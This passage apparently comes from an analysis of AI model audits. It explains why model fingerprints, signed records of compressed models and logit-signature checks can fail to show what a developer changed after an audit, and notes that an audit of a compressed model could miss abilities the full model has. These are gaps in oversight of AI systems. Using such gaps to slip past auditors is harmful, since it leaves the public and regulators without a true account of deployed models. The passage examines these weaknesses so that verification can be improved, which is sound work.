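A fingerprint can't show how much a model has changed. A harmless fix and a complete retraining both produce a new one, so a developer that updates its model every few weeks needs either constant audits or a rule for which updates require one. Schnabl's design also lets a developer audit a compressed model and sell the full one, with a signed record that the compressed version came from the full one. In tests of the design, the compressed model scored 7.5 points lower on general knowledge, partly because of other settings, so an audit of it could miss abilities that the full model has.

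Checks by customers also don't cover models that a company uses only internally, such as the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

Checking the public product with the logit signature that Finlayson and colleagues found would take less computation, if the developer let auditors see enough scores during the audit and after release. A mismatch would show that the last layer had changed, but a match wouldn't rule out changes to the layers before it.
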